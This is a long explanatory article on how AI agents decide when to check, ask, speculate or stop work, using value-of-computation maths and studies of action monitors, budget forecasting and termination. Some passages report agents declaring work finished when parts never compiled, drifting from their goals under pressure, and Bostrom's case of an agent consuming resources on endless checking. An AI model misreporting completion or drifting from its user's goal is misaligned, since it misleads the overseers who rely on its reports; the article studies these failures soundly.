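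A follow-up with eight new tasks included one with an ambiguous specification, and a file in the project contained the missing requirements. Claude Sonnet 5 passed the hidden tests in all five runs without the instruction to stop early, but failed them in three of five runs with it because it never read that file. The visible tests passed even in the failed runs, so the agent had met the condition for stopping and had no sign that anything was wrong.

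Five runs per group is a very small sample, and all ten runs used the same model and task. If the instruction had no effect, all three failures would fall in the group that received it by chance about one time in twelve. The result is a reason to test such instructions on ambiguous tasks, but it can't show how often they cause failures.

The explanation is plausible, though, because the agent never opened the file that contained the answer. Weinberger and Hozez recommend that efficiency instructions still require the agent to inspect the project's files when a specification is ambiguous. For the sales report, the instruction could be to make the smallest fix that works, but to read the report's documentation before deciding what "works" means.

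## When is a check or a question worth its cost?

A check is worth running if, on average, the wasted work it prevents outweighs the tokens and time it takes and the useful work it stops by mistake. Tasks that take little time and few tokens often aren't worth checking, and sometimes the best way to find out whether a step helps is to run it.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises their definition, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the program's decision minus the cost of computing. A program should stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

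If the program acts straight after a computation $c$, the value is:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best choice after } c] - \text{value of the best choice now} - \text{cost}(c)$$

The same calculation applies to reading a log. Suppose the agent investigating the late sales report is about to add an index, which costs \$6, and there is a 50% chance that a slow query caused the delay. Adding the index without checking wastes \$3 on average. If reading the log costs 10 cents and always reveals the cause, it saves a net \$2.90 on average. If the agent would add the index whatever the log showed, reading it loses 10 cents.

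There is also a limit to how much investigation is worthwhile. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that if every computation has the same cost, the average number the best policy performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by that cost. Here, knowing the cause for certain is worth \$3, so if each inspection costs 50 cents, the best policy would make at most six on average.

Comparing every possible sequence of computations is usually too much work. A common shortcut is the myopic rule, under which a program computes only if one more computation would be worthwhile even if it were the last. *Selecting Computations* shows that whenever a program following this rule would compute, so would one following the best policy. The program can therefore stop too early, but it never continues longer than it should. For example, it might skip two log files that reveal the cause of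 a failure only when read together.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies similar reasoning to software that offers help. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

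The decision depends on four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the user. $A$ means that the software acts, and $G$ means that the user has the goal in question. Here are invented values for an agent that could build a dashboard:

| | The user wants a dashboard | The user doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | $u(A,G) = 1.0$ | $u(A,\neg G) = 0.2$ |
| Don't build it | $u(\neg A,G) = 0.6$ | $u(\neg A,\neg G) = 1.0$ |

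If $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities of acting and not acting are:

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Setting them equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which the software should act:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

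The numerator is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want the task done, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit of acting when they do. For the dashboard, $p^* = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4)$, or about 67%, so the agent should build it only if it is at least two-thirds sure the user wants one.

Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user, which is usually less annoying than unwanted help but slower than giving wanted help straight away. If asking has a utility of 0.95 whether or not the user wants the dashboard, it is the best choice when the probability that they want it is between 12.5% and about 94%. But if the agent has to wait until morning for an answer and the utility of asking drops to 0.7, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should build the dashboard only if the probability is above 67%.

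The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the software should be more certain before acting. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because going without help then does more harm.

All of this requires a reasonable estimate of $p$. LookOut had a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails and kept learning from what its user did. An agent that has never worked for a user before has much less evidence for its estimate.

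### A break-even rule for checks

A similar rule can show when it is worth checking a proposed sub-task before running it. Let $q$ be the chance that the sub-task is useless and $C$ the cost of running it. The check costs $k$ and catches a share $d$ of useless sub-tasks. It also wrongly flags a share $f$ of useful ones, and each false alarm causes a loss $L$, mostly from delay and replanning.

The check saves $C$ when the sub-task is useless and the check catches it, which happens with probability $qd$. It loses $L$ when the sub-task is useful and the check flags it anyway, which happens with probability $(1-q)f$. The agent pays $k$ every time. The check therefore pays if:

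$$qdC > k + (1-q)fL$$

Suppose 10% of sub-tasks are useless, a check costs 20 cents and a false alarm costs \$2. For the detection and false-alarm rates, take 0.77 and 0.07, which are close to DeAction's results in the tests by Ning and colleagues. The other numbers are invented. The break-even cost is then:

$$C = \frac{0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.07 \times 2}{0.1 \times 0.77} \approx \$4.23$$

A check is worth its cost for a \$20 sub-task, where it saves \$1.54 on average and costs 33 cents, but not for a 10-cent action, where it saves less than a cent.

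Checking a single action can cost much less than 20 cents, but the check still isn't worth its cost in the 10-cent case. DeAction cost about 1.1 cents per step. If a false alarm costs only 10 cents because the agent has to propose another action, the break-even cost is about 22 cents. DeAction's cheaper setup, at 0.37 cents per step, lowers the break-even cost to about 13 cents, which is still more than 10 cents.

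The costs of small actions add up, but checking the whole sub-task once is cheaper than checking each action. If building a dashboard takes 200 actions that cost 10 cents each, checking every action would add about \$2 in fees. If the sub-task was useful, a 7% false-alarm rate would also cause about 14 interruptions.

The detection rate is probably optimistic for wasted work. DeAction caught 67.7% of actions that were harmless but irrelevant, and at that rate the break-even cost rises to about \$4.80. If a check caught only a quarter of useless sub-tasks, the break-even cost would be \$13.

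### What to include in the costs

$C$ should cover everything the user loses if the sub-task is useless, including the time spent reviewing it. If porting the sales report costs \$3 in model fees and \$30 of a developer's time to review, $C$ is \$33. If $C$ included only the fees, it would fall below the break-even cost.

Irreversible effects matter even more. Deleting a file costs almost nothing, but deleting the wrong one might cost the user \$500. Even if only 1% of proposed deletions are mistakes, a check with the same detection rate prevents \$3.85 of damage on average, over ten times what it costs.

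The loss from a false alarm, $L$, depends on what happens after the check flags a sub-task. If the agent can explain itself or propose something else, \$2 may be about right. If the harness drops the sub-task, the user loses whatever it was worth. For example, if the check wrongly flags the test of the fix and going without the test costs the user \$50, then $L$ is \$50 and the break-even cost rises to about \$44.

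The same formula applies to asking the user. If a question takes two minutes of a \$60-an-hour employee's time, $k$ is \$2. Assuming the user always knows the answer, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If 10% of sub-tasks are useless, a question is then worth asking when the sub-task would cost more than \$20. If the agent has no idea whether the user wants the sub-task and $q$ is 50%, the threshold falls to \$4.

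If somebody is there to answer, the agent can also run the automatic check first and ask only about sub-tasks that the check flags. With the numbers above, the check flags 14% of sub-tasks, so questions add an average of 28 cents per check. The user can clear the false alarms, which removes the \$50 loss and lowers the break-even cost from \$44 to about \$6.

### When useless work is rare, most flags are wrong

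DeAction achieved 89.9% precision on a benchmark in which 44% of the actions were misaligned. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 86 of the 1,264 aligned actions, a false-alarm rate of 6.8%.

If only 5% of 10,000 actions are misaligned, the check catches 76.8% of those 500, or 384. It also flags 6.8% of the other 9,500, which is about 650 false alarms. Only 37% of its flags are then correct, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before.

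Rarity also raises the break-even cost. The following figures use the same check as in the \$4.23 example, with $L$ at \$2:

| Share of sub-tasks that are useless | Share of flags that are right | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 90% | \$0.82 |
| 30% | 83% | \$1.29 |
| 10% | 55% | \$4.23 |
| 5% | 37% | \$8.65 |
| 2% | 18% | \$21.90 |

A check can save more money than it loses even when most of its flags are wrong. At 5%, a flag on a \$20 sub-task saves about \$7.30 on average and loses about \$1.30 to false alarms.

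The false-alarm rate may change outside the benchmark too. With GPT-5.1 Instant, it was about 25% on the benchmark but probably lower in live runs on ordinary tasks, where DeAction flagged only 15.9% of all steps. One likely reason is that the benchmark leaves out many routine steps that are easy to approve. Anyone using the break-even rule should estimate $q$, $d$ and $f$ from their own agents' runs.

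### Running the work instead of checking it

When work is cheap and reversible, running it can be better than spending time deciding whether to run it. With the chances assumed earlier for the three possible causes of the late report, investigating them one at a time takes 1.7 inspections on average. Investigating all three at once always requires three inspections, but they finish in the time of one. If each inspection takes ten minutes and costs 10 cents, the agent pays an extra 13 cents and saves seven minutes on average, which is a good deal if somebody is waiting for the answer.

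In speculative execution, a program guesses what the agent will do next, starts on it early and throws the work away if the guess was wrong. Computer processors have long done this with instructions.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested guessing ahead in chess games between two AI players. While one player thought about its move, a faster version of the model guessed three likely moves, and the other player started working out a reply to each. At least one guess was right in 54.7% of rounds, which cut the playing time by 19.5%. In a simulated online shop, the guesses matched 22% to 38% of the agent's tool calls.

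They also derived a formula for the time saved over a long run:

$$\text{share of time saved} = \frac{p_n}{1+p_n} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $p_n$ is the chance that at least one of $n$ guesses is right, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the speeds of the guessing model and the real step. Even perfect, instant guesses cut the running time by at most half, because after a correct guess the agent uses the prepared result and doesn't speculate again until the following step.

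The discarded work can be expensive. Ye and colleagues give a matching formula for cost, which assumes that real and speculative work cost the same per second. With three different guesses and the hit rate from chess, the formula implies that the agent spends 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as it would without speculation, which is a lot for finishing a fifth sooner.

A more selective agent applies the value of computation again: it adds guesses in order of confidence and stops when the next one wouldn't raise the chance of a hit enough to justify its cost. In the chess experiment, pursuing only guesses with an estimated chance above 50% added the least cost of any speculative strategy tested and saved more time than always pursuing one or two. *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (2025) also adjusts the amount of speculation to balance time against cost.

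Coding agents are harder to speed up this way. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Predictions of the agent's next action were exactly right 20.9% of the time, but the chance of predicting three actions in a row was 2.4%. Most tool calls also finished too quickly for a head start to matter, and 17% of calls accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools.

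AOSpec therefore concentrates on the slow calls. It runs likely commands early in isolated copies of the environment, and predicts what commands will return so that the agent can continue before they finish. In simulations based on the recorded runs, this saved 11.8% to 32.5% of the total time, with the largest savings for the fastest models. Simply guessing the next action saved almost nothing in most settings. AOSpec normally allows up to eight early commands and five predicted results at once, so it discards most of this extra work, and the reported savings are only in time, not money.

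Experience can improve the guesses. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the guessing model a record of earlier tasks and of its own mistakes. Across six benchmarks, a single guess was right 12.5% to 20.5% of the time without this memory and 17.4% to 40.0% with the best version of it, so most guesses were still wrong.

A guess that turns out wrong isn't necessarily wasted work as defined here, since a guess with a 20% chance of saving several minutes can be expected to help if the user values that time. If a report is due by morning and the agent will finish it by 2 a.m. anyway, finishing at 1 a.m. doesn't help the user, and the extra spending on guesses is wasted.

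In one experiment, trying things out while thinking was faster and cheaper than thinking alone. Ye and colleagues had agents tune a setting that controls how Linux shares processor time between programs. A slow, careful model working alone took about 200 seconds to find the best value and cost 2.18 cents. When a faster model tried a new value every second while the slow one was thinking, the pair found the best value in about 13 seconds for 0.17 cents. A bad value did little damage because the next one replaced it. But the saving depended on stopping promptly, because running the pair for the full 200 seconds would have cost 7.83 cents.

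Many actions are hard to undo. Ye and colleagues limit speculation to work that the agent can reverse or run in isolation, which rules out placing an order or deleting records. Speculate with Memory starts tool calls early only if they are on a fixed list of read-only actions. AOSpec can discard changes to files but doesn't cover effects outside the file system, such as a sent email.

Speculative execution also doesn't test whether the work serves the user. These systems predict what the agent will do, so they would also help an agent finish a useless dashboard sooner. A harness could still run an action in an isolated copy during the check and keep the result only if the action passes. This could hide some of the delay from checks like DeAction's, which took about a quarter of the time for each step in live tests.

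### Deciding whether to check also costs something

Using the break-even rule also takes effort. Someone has to estimate the resources the sub-task would use and the chance that it is useless, and an agent could put more effort into those estimates than the check would take. It could then consider whether the estimates were worth making, and so on without end. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem" and avoids it by accepting that the top level of reasoning won't be optimal.

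*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a limited amount of reasoning about what to compute can work better than either perfect reasoning or none. The paper also argues that perfect reasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution using more computation.

In practice, people can do most of this reasoning in advance and give the agent fixed rules. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set the thresholds directly without calculating any utilities, and LookOut let its users do so. For an agent, the rules could depend on roughly how much a sub-task costs and whether its effects can be undone:

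| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Run it | Check it first |
| Expensive | Check it first | Check it, then ask the user |

The agent investigating the sales report could then read the log, time the queries and try an index on a copy of the database without checking first. It would check before starting the port because the port would take a lot of work, and before deleting an old backup because the backup might be impossible to recover. It would ask the user before moving the company's only copy of its sales data to a new system.

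Rough categories are good enough because mistakes near the threshold lose little money. With a break-even cost of \$4.23, skipping the check on a \$6 sub-task loses about 14 cents on average. Large errors matter more, and agents tend to underestimate their own token use, so the categories shouldn't depend on the agent's forecast alone. A harness could use the past costs of similar sub-tasks and treat unfamiliar ones as expensive.

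## When should an agent stop work it has begun?

There are four reasons to stop, and any of them could come up while an agent is fixing the late sales report:

- It has reached the goal. The report arrives on time with the right figures.
- It can no longer reach the goal. The fix needs a database password that the agent doesn't have, and nobody can supply it.
- The rest of the work would cost more than the result is worth. The port to a new framework is half done and needs another \$60, but the user would pay only \$40 for a punctual report.
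- The user no longer wants the result. The company has dropped the nightly report.

The third reason depends on a forecast. If $p$ is the chance that continuing succeeds, $V$ is the value of success and $c$ is the remaining cost, the agent should continue only if $pV > c$. The formula doesn't include what the agent has already spent. A port that has cost \$200 so far still isn't worth another \$60, while a run far over budget may be worth finishing if it needs only one more dollar.

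The agent usually learns of the fourth reason only from the user, so it has to notice new messages. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a coding agent that doesn't start another turn on its own while a message from the user is waiting.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that reviewed all four reasons after every action would spend much of its time on reviews. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people shouldn't constantly reconsider their plans. People have limited time to think, and a plan lets them settle a question once instead of reopening it at every step. Plans also help people coordinate. If you keep reconsidering whether to meet a friend at noon, neither of you can arrange the rest of the day. But Bratman didn't think people should stick to a plan whatever happens, so an agent still has to decide when to reconsider.

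David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) using Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and vanish. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and the grid keeps changing while the agent plans. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

Bold agents, which seldom stopped to review their plans, did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reviewing plans that were still good. Faster change favored cautious agents, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Bold agents also did better if they reconsidered as soon as their target hole disappeared.

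A simple calculation shows why the rate of change matters. Suppose a review costs $r$, each step costs $c$, and there is a chance $\lambda$ at each step that something makes the current plan useless. An agent that reviews its plan every $n$ steps pays $r/n$ per step for reviews. It also takes about $n/2$ useless steps before it notices a change, so its average loss per step is roughly:

$$\frac{r}{n} + \frac{\lambda c n}{2}, \quad \text{which is smallest at} \quad n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{\lambda c}}$$

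If a review costs 5 cents, a step costs 10 cents and the chance of a change is 1% per step, the agent should review its plan every 10 steps. If the chance is 0.01%, it should do so every 100 steps.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge let an agent decide for itself when to reconsider its intentions. The agent used Russell and Wefald's value of computation, and reconsidered only when it expected reconsidering to be worth more than acting. In their tests, it outperformed agents with fixed policies for reconsidering.

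A language-model agent working overnight in its own copy of a codebase may face few outside changes, which favours boldness, but every result can change what it knows. If it learns from the log that the shops sent their figures late, its plan to add an index is out of date even though the database hasn't changed. It is therefore better to review the plan after a failed step, a surprising result or a new message than after a fixed number of steps.

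### Can an agent tell that it won't finish?

To stop a hopeless run early, an agent has to recognise that it is hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B). The models worked in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that required several searches, bug reports from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and space.

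The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget. They then replayed it to the same model turn by turn, and after each turn asked for a lower and upper bound on the budget still needed. The model could also answer that finishing within the budget was impossible. For runs that succeeded, an interval from $L$ to $H$ scored points only if it contained the true remaining cost $R$, and narrower intervals scored more:

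$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{H-L}{R}\right)$$

If a run needed another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 scored 0.7.

The forecasts were poor. On SWE-bench, between 6.5% and 44.3% of intervals contained the true cost, depending on the model. In every environment, models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still forecast success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

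Lin and colleagues conclude that doing a task well and predicting the resources it will take are largely separate abilities, with a correlation of about 0.35. It isn't clear which measure of prediction this figure uses, because they link it to the accuracy of the intervals in one place and to the feasibility judgments in another. Their published results for the three environments with a success rate give a correlation of roughly 0.45 for either measure. Neither figure is precise, with only 15 combinations of model and environment, but both are low enough that a capable agent could still forecast badly.

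### How many good runs would early stopping have ended?

Poor forecasts can still be useful. Ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues don't say how many successful runs that is, but each model did 448 runs. If the drop refers to all of them, stopping early would have ended about 7 to 19 successful runs per model.

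The reported false-abort rate of 2.2% to 6.6% counts single predictions and is probably too low. It is described as a share of the predictions made during successful runs, but the totals seem to include failed runs too. For example, Qwen3-235B solved only about nine of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, yet its false-abort rate for Sokoban covers 1,038 predictions.

The warehouse accounted for 545 of the 562 false alarms. Success there was partly artificial, because the researchers set each run's cash target and resource limits so that half the runs would count as failures. On SWE-bench, there were no false alarms in 512 sampled predictions per model, and stopping early would have saved 7% to 51% of the tokens in failed runs. This is encouraging for coding agents, although the sample left out many turns where a false alarm could have occurred.

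The savings also don't account for the compute used to ask for a forecast after every turn. A harness could use less by asking less often, perhaps when a run has used half its budget or when several steps in a row have failed.

Training improved the forecasts unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban runs labelled with the right answers. Its accuracy at judging whether a run could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test cases were feasible, so always answering "feasible" would have scored 50%, and part of the gain probably came from learning the required answer format. The model was less reliable at predicting a range for a run's resource use. Training on the labelled runs raised the share of ranges that contained the actual resource use from 10.5% to between 26% and 53%, depending on how wide the target ranges were. After further training by trial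 and error, the share was no higher than 47%. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept 17% to 36% of their score, so a company would probably have to train such a forecaster on its own kind of work.

### Reasonable steps in a hopeless task

When Zeng and colleagues cut agents off from the internet, the agents kept retrying blocked actions. Their measured share of waste still fell, because each retry looked reasonable.

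A single retry is often reasonable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the network is unreliable, in which case each attempt works half the time, and a 50% chance that somebody has blocked access. The first attempt then has a 25% chance of working. After five failures, the chance that the next one works is only about 1.5%. An agent that ignores those failures will still estimate 25%.

Comparing each tool call with earlier ones doesn't solve this either, because the agent may try a different download site each time. All the sites depend on the same missing connection, so a useful check has to identify what the remaining options have in common. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the harness should detect this kind of shared constraint, tell the model about it and end the run if further progress is unlikely. The task still fails, but the user finds out after ten minutes instead of in the morning.

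### Who decides that the work is done?

Agents also misjudge whether they have succeeded. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a framework for analysing failed runs, calls it a termination miss when an agent carries on after producing its final answer, and premature termination when it stops before meeting the requirements. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an extreme case of stopping early. An agent with a full research task wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and ended the run after four turns without running any experiments.

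One remedy is to let a separate model decide. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains how Claude Code does this. The user sets a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". Whenever the agent finishes a turn, which here means everything it does before handing control back to the user, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation. It returns one of three verdicts:

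- Not yet met. The agent starts another turn, with the evaluator's reason as guidance.
- Met. The goal ends as achieved.
- Impossible. The goal ends as failed.

The user can add a limit, such as stopping after 20 turns. Claude Code also ends the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. That check wouldn't stop the agents without internet access, because they used tools constantly. The evaluator would have to detect that their task was impossible.

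This arrangement mostly guards against stopping too early, because the evaluator runs only when the agent is about to hand back control. It can't interrupt an agent that fixes a bug in the first five minutes of a turn and then spends an hour checking the fix. The evaluator also can't run commands or open files, so it can't verify that tests pass unless the agent shows their output. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate.

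In OpenAI's Codex, the model doing the work marks the goal as complete after comparing it with evidence such as test results. Running out of budget is a separate outcome, after which the agent must report its progress and what is blocking it. VentureBeat describes a case that shows the risk of letting the worker decide. An agent moving a company's code to a new system finished with everything apparently in order, but several parts had never compiled, and nobody noticed for days.

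A separate judge may be unreliable. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) compared several ways of approving completion on synthetic data-lookup tasks. Half the runs started with all the evidence in place, so stopping was correct, and the other half started with some evidence missing.

| What approved the stop | Stopped too early (of 66) | Continued needlessly (of 66) | Finished with full evidence (of 132) |
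|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rules copied from an existing agent | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model often made both mistakes, and despite its caution, fewer of its runs finished properly than under the permissive rules. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older and cheaper, so a current one would probably do better.

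The certificate check is an ordinary program. Someone first lists the answers the task requires and the calculations allowed. The agent must then link each answer to recorded tool results. The program checks that those results exist, succeeded and concern the right item and dates, then recalculates the answer. For the sales report, a claim that the report arrived at 5:42 would have to link to last night's log entry, not Tuesday's. Compared with the copied rules, this added about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each run and nearly one extra decision per run.

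The perfect scores are limited evidence because Liu designed both the faults and the check, and the method needs a complete list of requirements in advance. If the user forgot to say that the totals must stay the same, a report with the wrong totals would pass the check.

### How long agents carry on after a correct fix

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how much coding agents do after they have solved the task. The researchers saved the code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. The agents never saw those tests.

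| Model and benchmark | Steps taken after the first correct version (median) | First edit already correct | Final version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 37% | 66% | 92% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 54% | 48% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 80% | 96% |

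The first column of figures covers solved runs, and the other two cover every run that produced a correct version at some point. Testing and similar checks made up 48% to 63% of the later steps, and looking around the codebase made up another 15% to 29%. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had found a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

Not all of that extra work was waste. The agent couldn't see the official tests, so it didn't know that its fix was correct. An agent that always submitted its first edit would have kept 82% of the successes in the first row instead of 99%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, a model called Seed-OSS would have kept 38% instead of 96%. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the extra work, because some first edits were probably unfinished and the agent knew it. Even so, a rule to stop at the first plausible fix would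 lose far more than the 1% to 8% it could rescue.

The figures from Cim and colleagues are therefore an upper limit on what agents could save by making better decisions about when to stop. Weinberger and Hozez found that retesting what is already settled can use a lot of resources, so an agent also needs to judge how much checking is enough.

### Can an agent ever be certain enough to stop?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that some agents would never stop checking their work. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, and it has made them. It might have miscounted or misremembered, so a sensible agent would never set the probability that it failed to exactly zero. Another count would make it slightly more certain of success. If nothing in its goal penalizes recounting, then recounting is always better than stopping, and the agent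 could use ever more resources to rule out ever smaller doubts.

The argument assumes that checks use no resources the agent has to account for. If they do, the break-even rule for sub-tasks applies here too, and another check is worthwhile only if the loss it is expected to prevent outweighs the resources it uses.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sales fix is wrong, a wrong fix would cost the user \$50, and a check costs 50 cents and finds 80% of mistakes. The first check is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × \$50 = \$8. If the fix passes, the chance of a mistake falls to 4.8%, and a second check is worth \$1.90. If it passes again, the chance falls to about 1%, and a third check is worth only 40 cents. That is less than the check costs, so the agent should stop checking even though it can't be certain the fix is right. This assumes that each check looks for mistakes in a new way. Running the same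 test again on unchanged code normally gives the same result, so a second run isn't worth the cost.

An agent has a reason to keep checking forever only if its goal counts no downside to checking. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to include the downsides in the agent's goal, and to include every one the user cares about. An agent that counts tokens but ignores the load on the company's database could still check far too much.

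Another reply is to make the agent stop at a threshold, such as being 95% sure of success. Bostrom considered this and wasn't satisfied, because the agent could still choose a plan that uses vast resources to reach the threshold.

Current language-model agents don't fit the argument very well. They don't calculate the value of every further action, and they do stop, sometimes much too early. But an agent trained only on whether its final answer is right would have a weaker form of the same incentive, because it would not be penalized for extra checks.

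### When the agent's goal changes during the run

Every stopping rule above compares the work with a goal, which doesn't help if the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes this goal drift from ordinary loss of accuracy. An agent that drifts may do each step competently and still waste work.

*Technical Report* (2025) measured how far agents drifted from their goals in a simulated investment fund. The agent had a goal, such as maximising profit, and received messages pushing it towards another, such as cutting emissions. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could hold its goal for up to 100,000 tokens. Models failed to sell shares that no longer suited the goal more often than they bought the wrong ones.

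*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. So when a harness passes work from a cheap model to a stronger one, the stronger model may continue the earlier mistakes instead of correcting them.

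Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the goal actually changes. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the standing instructions from maximising profit to cutting emissions, without sending a message about it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering. A user who changes their mind during a run should therefore say so in a new message and not rely on the agent to notice an edited file.

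The share-trading runs lasted only 25 to 52 steps, so they provide little evidence about drift over a whole night. Preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room also suggest that the effect of taking over a drifted run depends heavily on the kind of task. Longer runs add the risk of compaction, in which the harness replaces much of the history with a summary when the context fills up. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with three models. Starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference for the two models with the largest context windows, but methods that discarded more of the history lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points.

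Recovery was fairly easy in the benchmarks because the goal stayed fixed and the agent's progress was saved on disk. The agent could reread most of what the summary left out, but not constraints that existed only in the conversation. If the sales user mentions in passing that nobody may touch the database before six, the summary can omit that constraint, and the agent then has no way to recover it. A harness can prevent this by saving the request and its limits to a file and having the agent reread the file after each compaction.

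## Can agents be trained to waste less work?

Training can shorten an agent's runs considerably. In the experiments below, trained agents mostly made 8% to 59% fewer tool calls, and their benchmark success usually stayed level or rose. It's harder to say whether they served users better, because every test had a fixed goal.

### Equal credit for useful and useless steps

Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, receives a reward, and the training makes actions from well-rewarded runs more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the agent attempts each task several times, and the software compares each run's reward $R$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

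$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every step in the run receives the same credit $A$. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix the late sales report and four succeed. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step in a successful run gets +1 and each step in a failed run gets −1. Training then makes the agent more likely to build an unwanted dashboard if a successful run included one, and less likely to start with a sensible look at the log if a failed run began that way.

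More attempts would correct some of these errors, but only if some of the attempts are efficient. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why efficient attempts are rare in long tasks. If each of $n$ steps has an independent chance $p$ of being useless, a run has no useless steps with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 10%, this probability is about 4% for 30 steps and 0.003% for 100.

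Penalising every tool call during training discourages necessary calls as well as wasted ones. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method, OTC, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls rises. The test used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Compared with training on correctness alone, OTC cut the average run from 31.0 to 21.2 turns, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.4%.

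Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) saw a worse result in *CARE-PO* when they used OTC to train a 27-billion-parameter model. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per run. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, they all receive the same penalty, so comparing them no longer shows whether a call would have been worthwhile.

### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

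To label the steps of a successful run, TrajEvolve retries the task without a step and the later steps that depended on it. If the task still succeeds, all the removed steps count as redundant. This is essentially Action Elimination, the planning method described earlier, run in a real or simulated environment instead of a formal model.

In one example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household games, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table.

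| Step | Action | Result of removing it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to drawer 1 | Step 2 becomes impossible, but the task succeeds | Redundant |
| 2 | Open drawer 1, which is empty | Already removed with step 1 | Redundant |
| 3 | Go to drawer 2 | Step 4 becomes impossible, but the task succeeds | Redundant |
| 4 | Open drawer 2, which holds a spoon | Already removed with step 3 | Redundant |
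| 5 | Go to the countertop, where the knife is | Steps 6, 8 and 10 become impossible | Necessary |
| 6 | Take the knife | Steps 8 and 10 become impossible | Necessary |
| 7 | Go to the sink | Step 8 becomes impossible | Necessary |
| 8 | Clean the knife | Every later step works, but the knife is dirty | Necessary |
| 9 | Go to the side table | Step 10 becomes impossible | Necessary |
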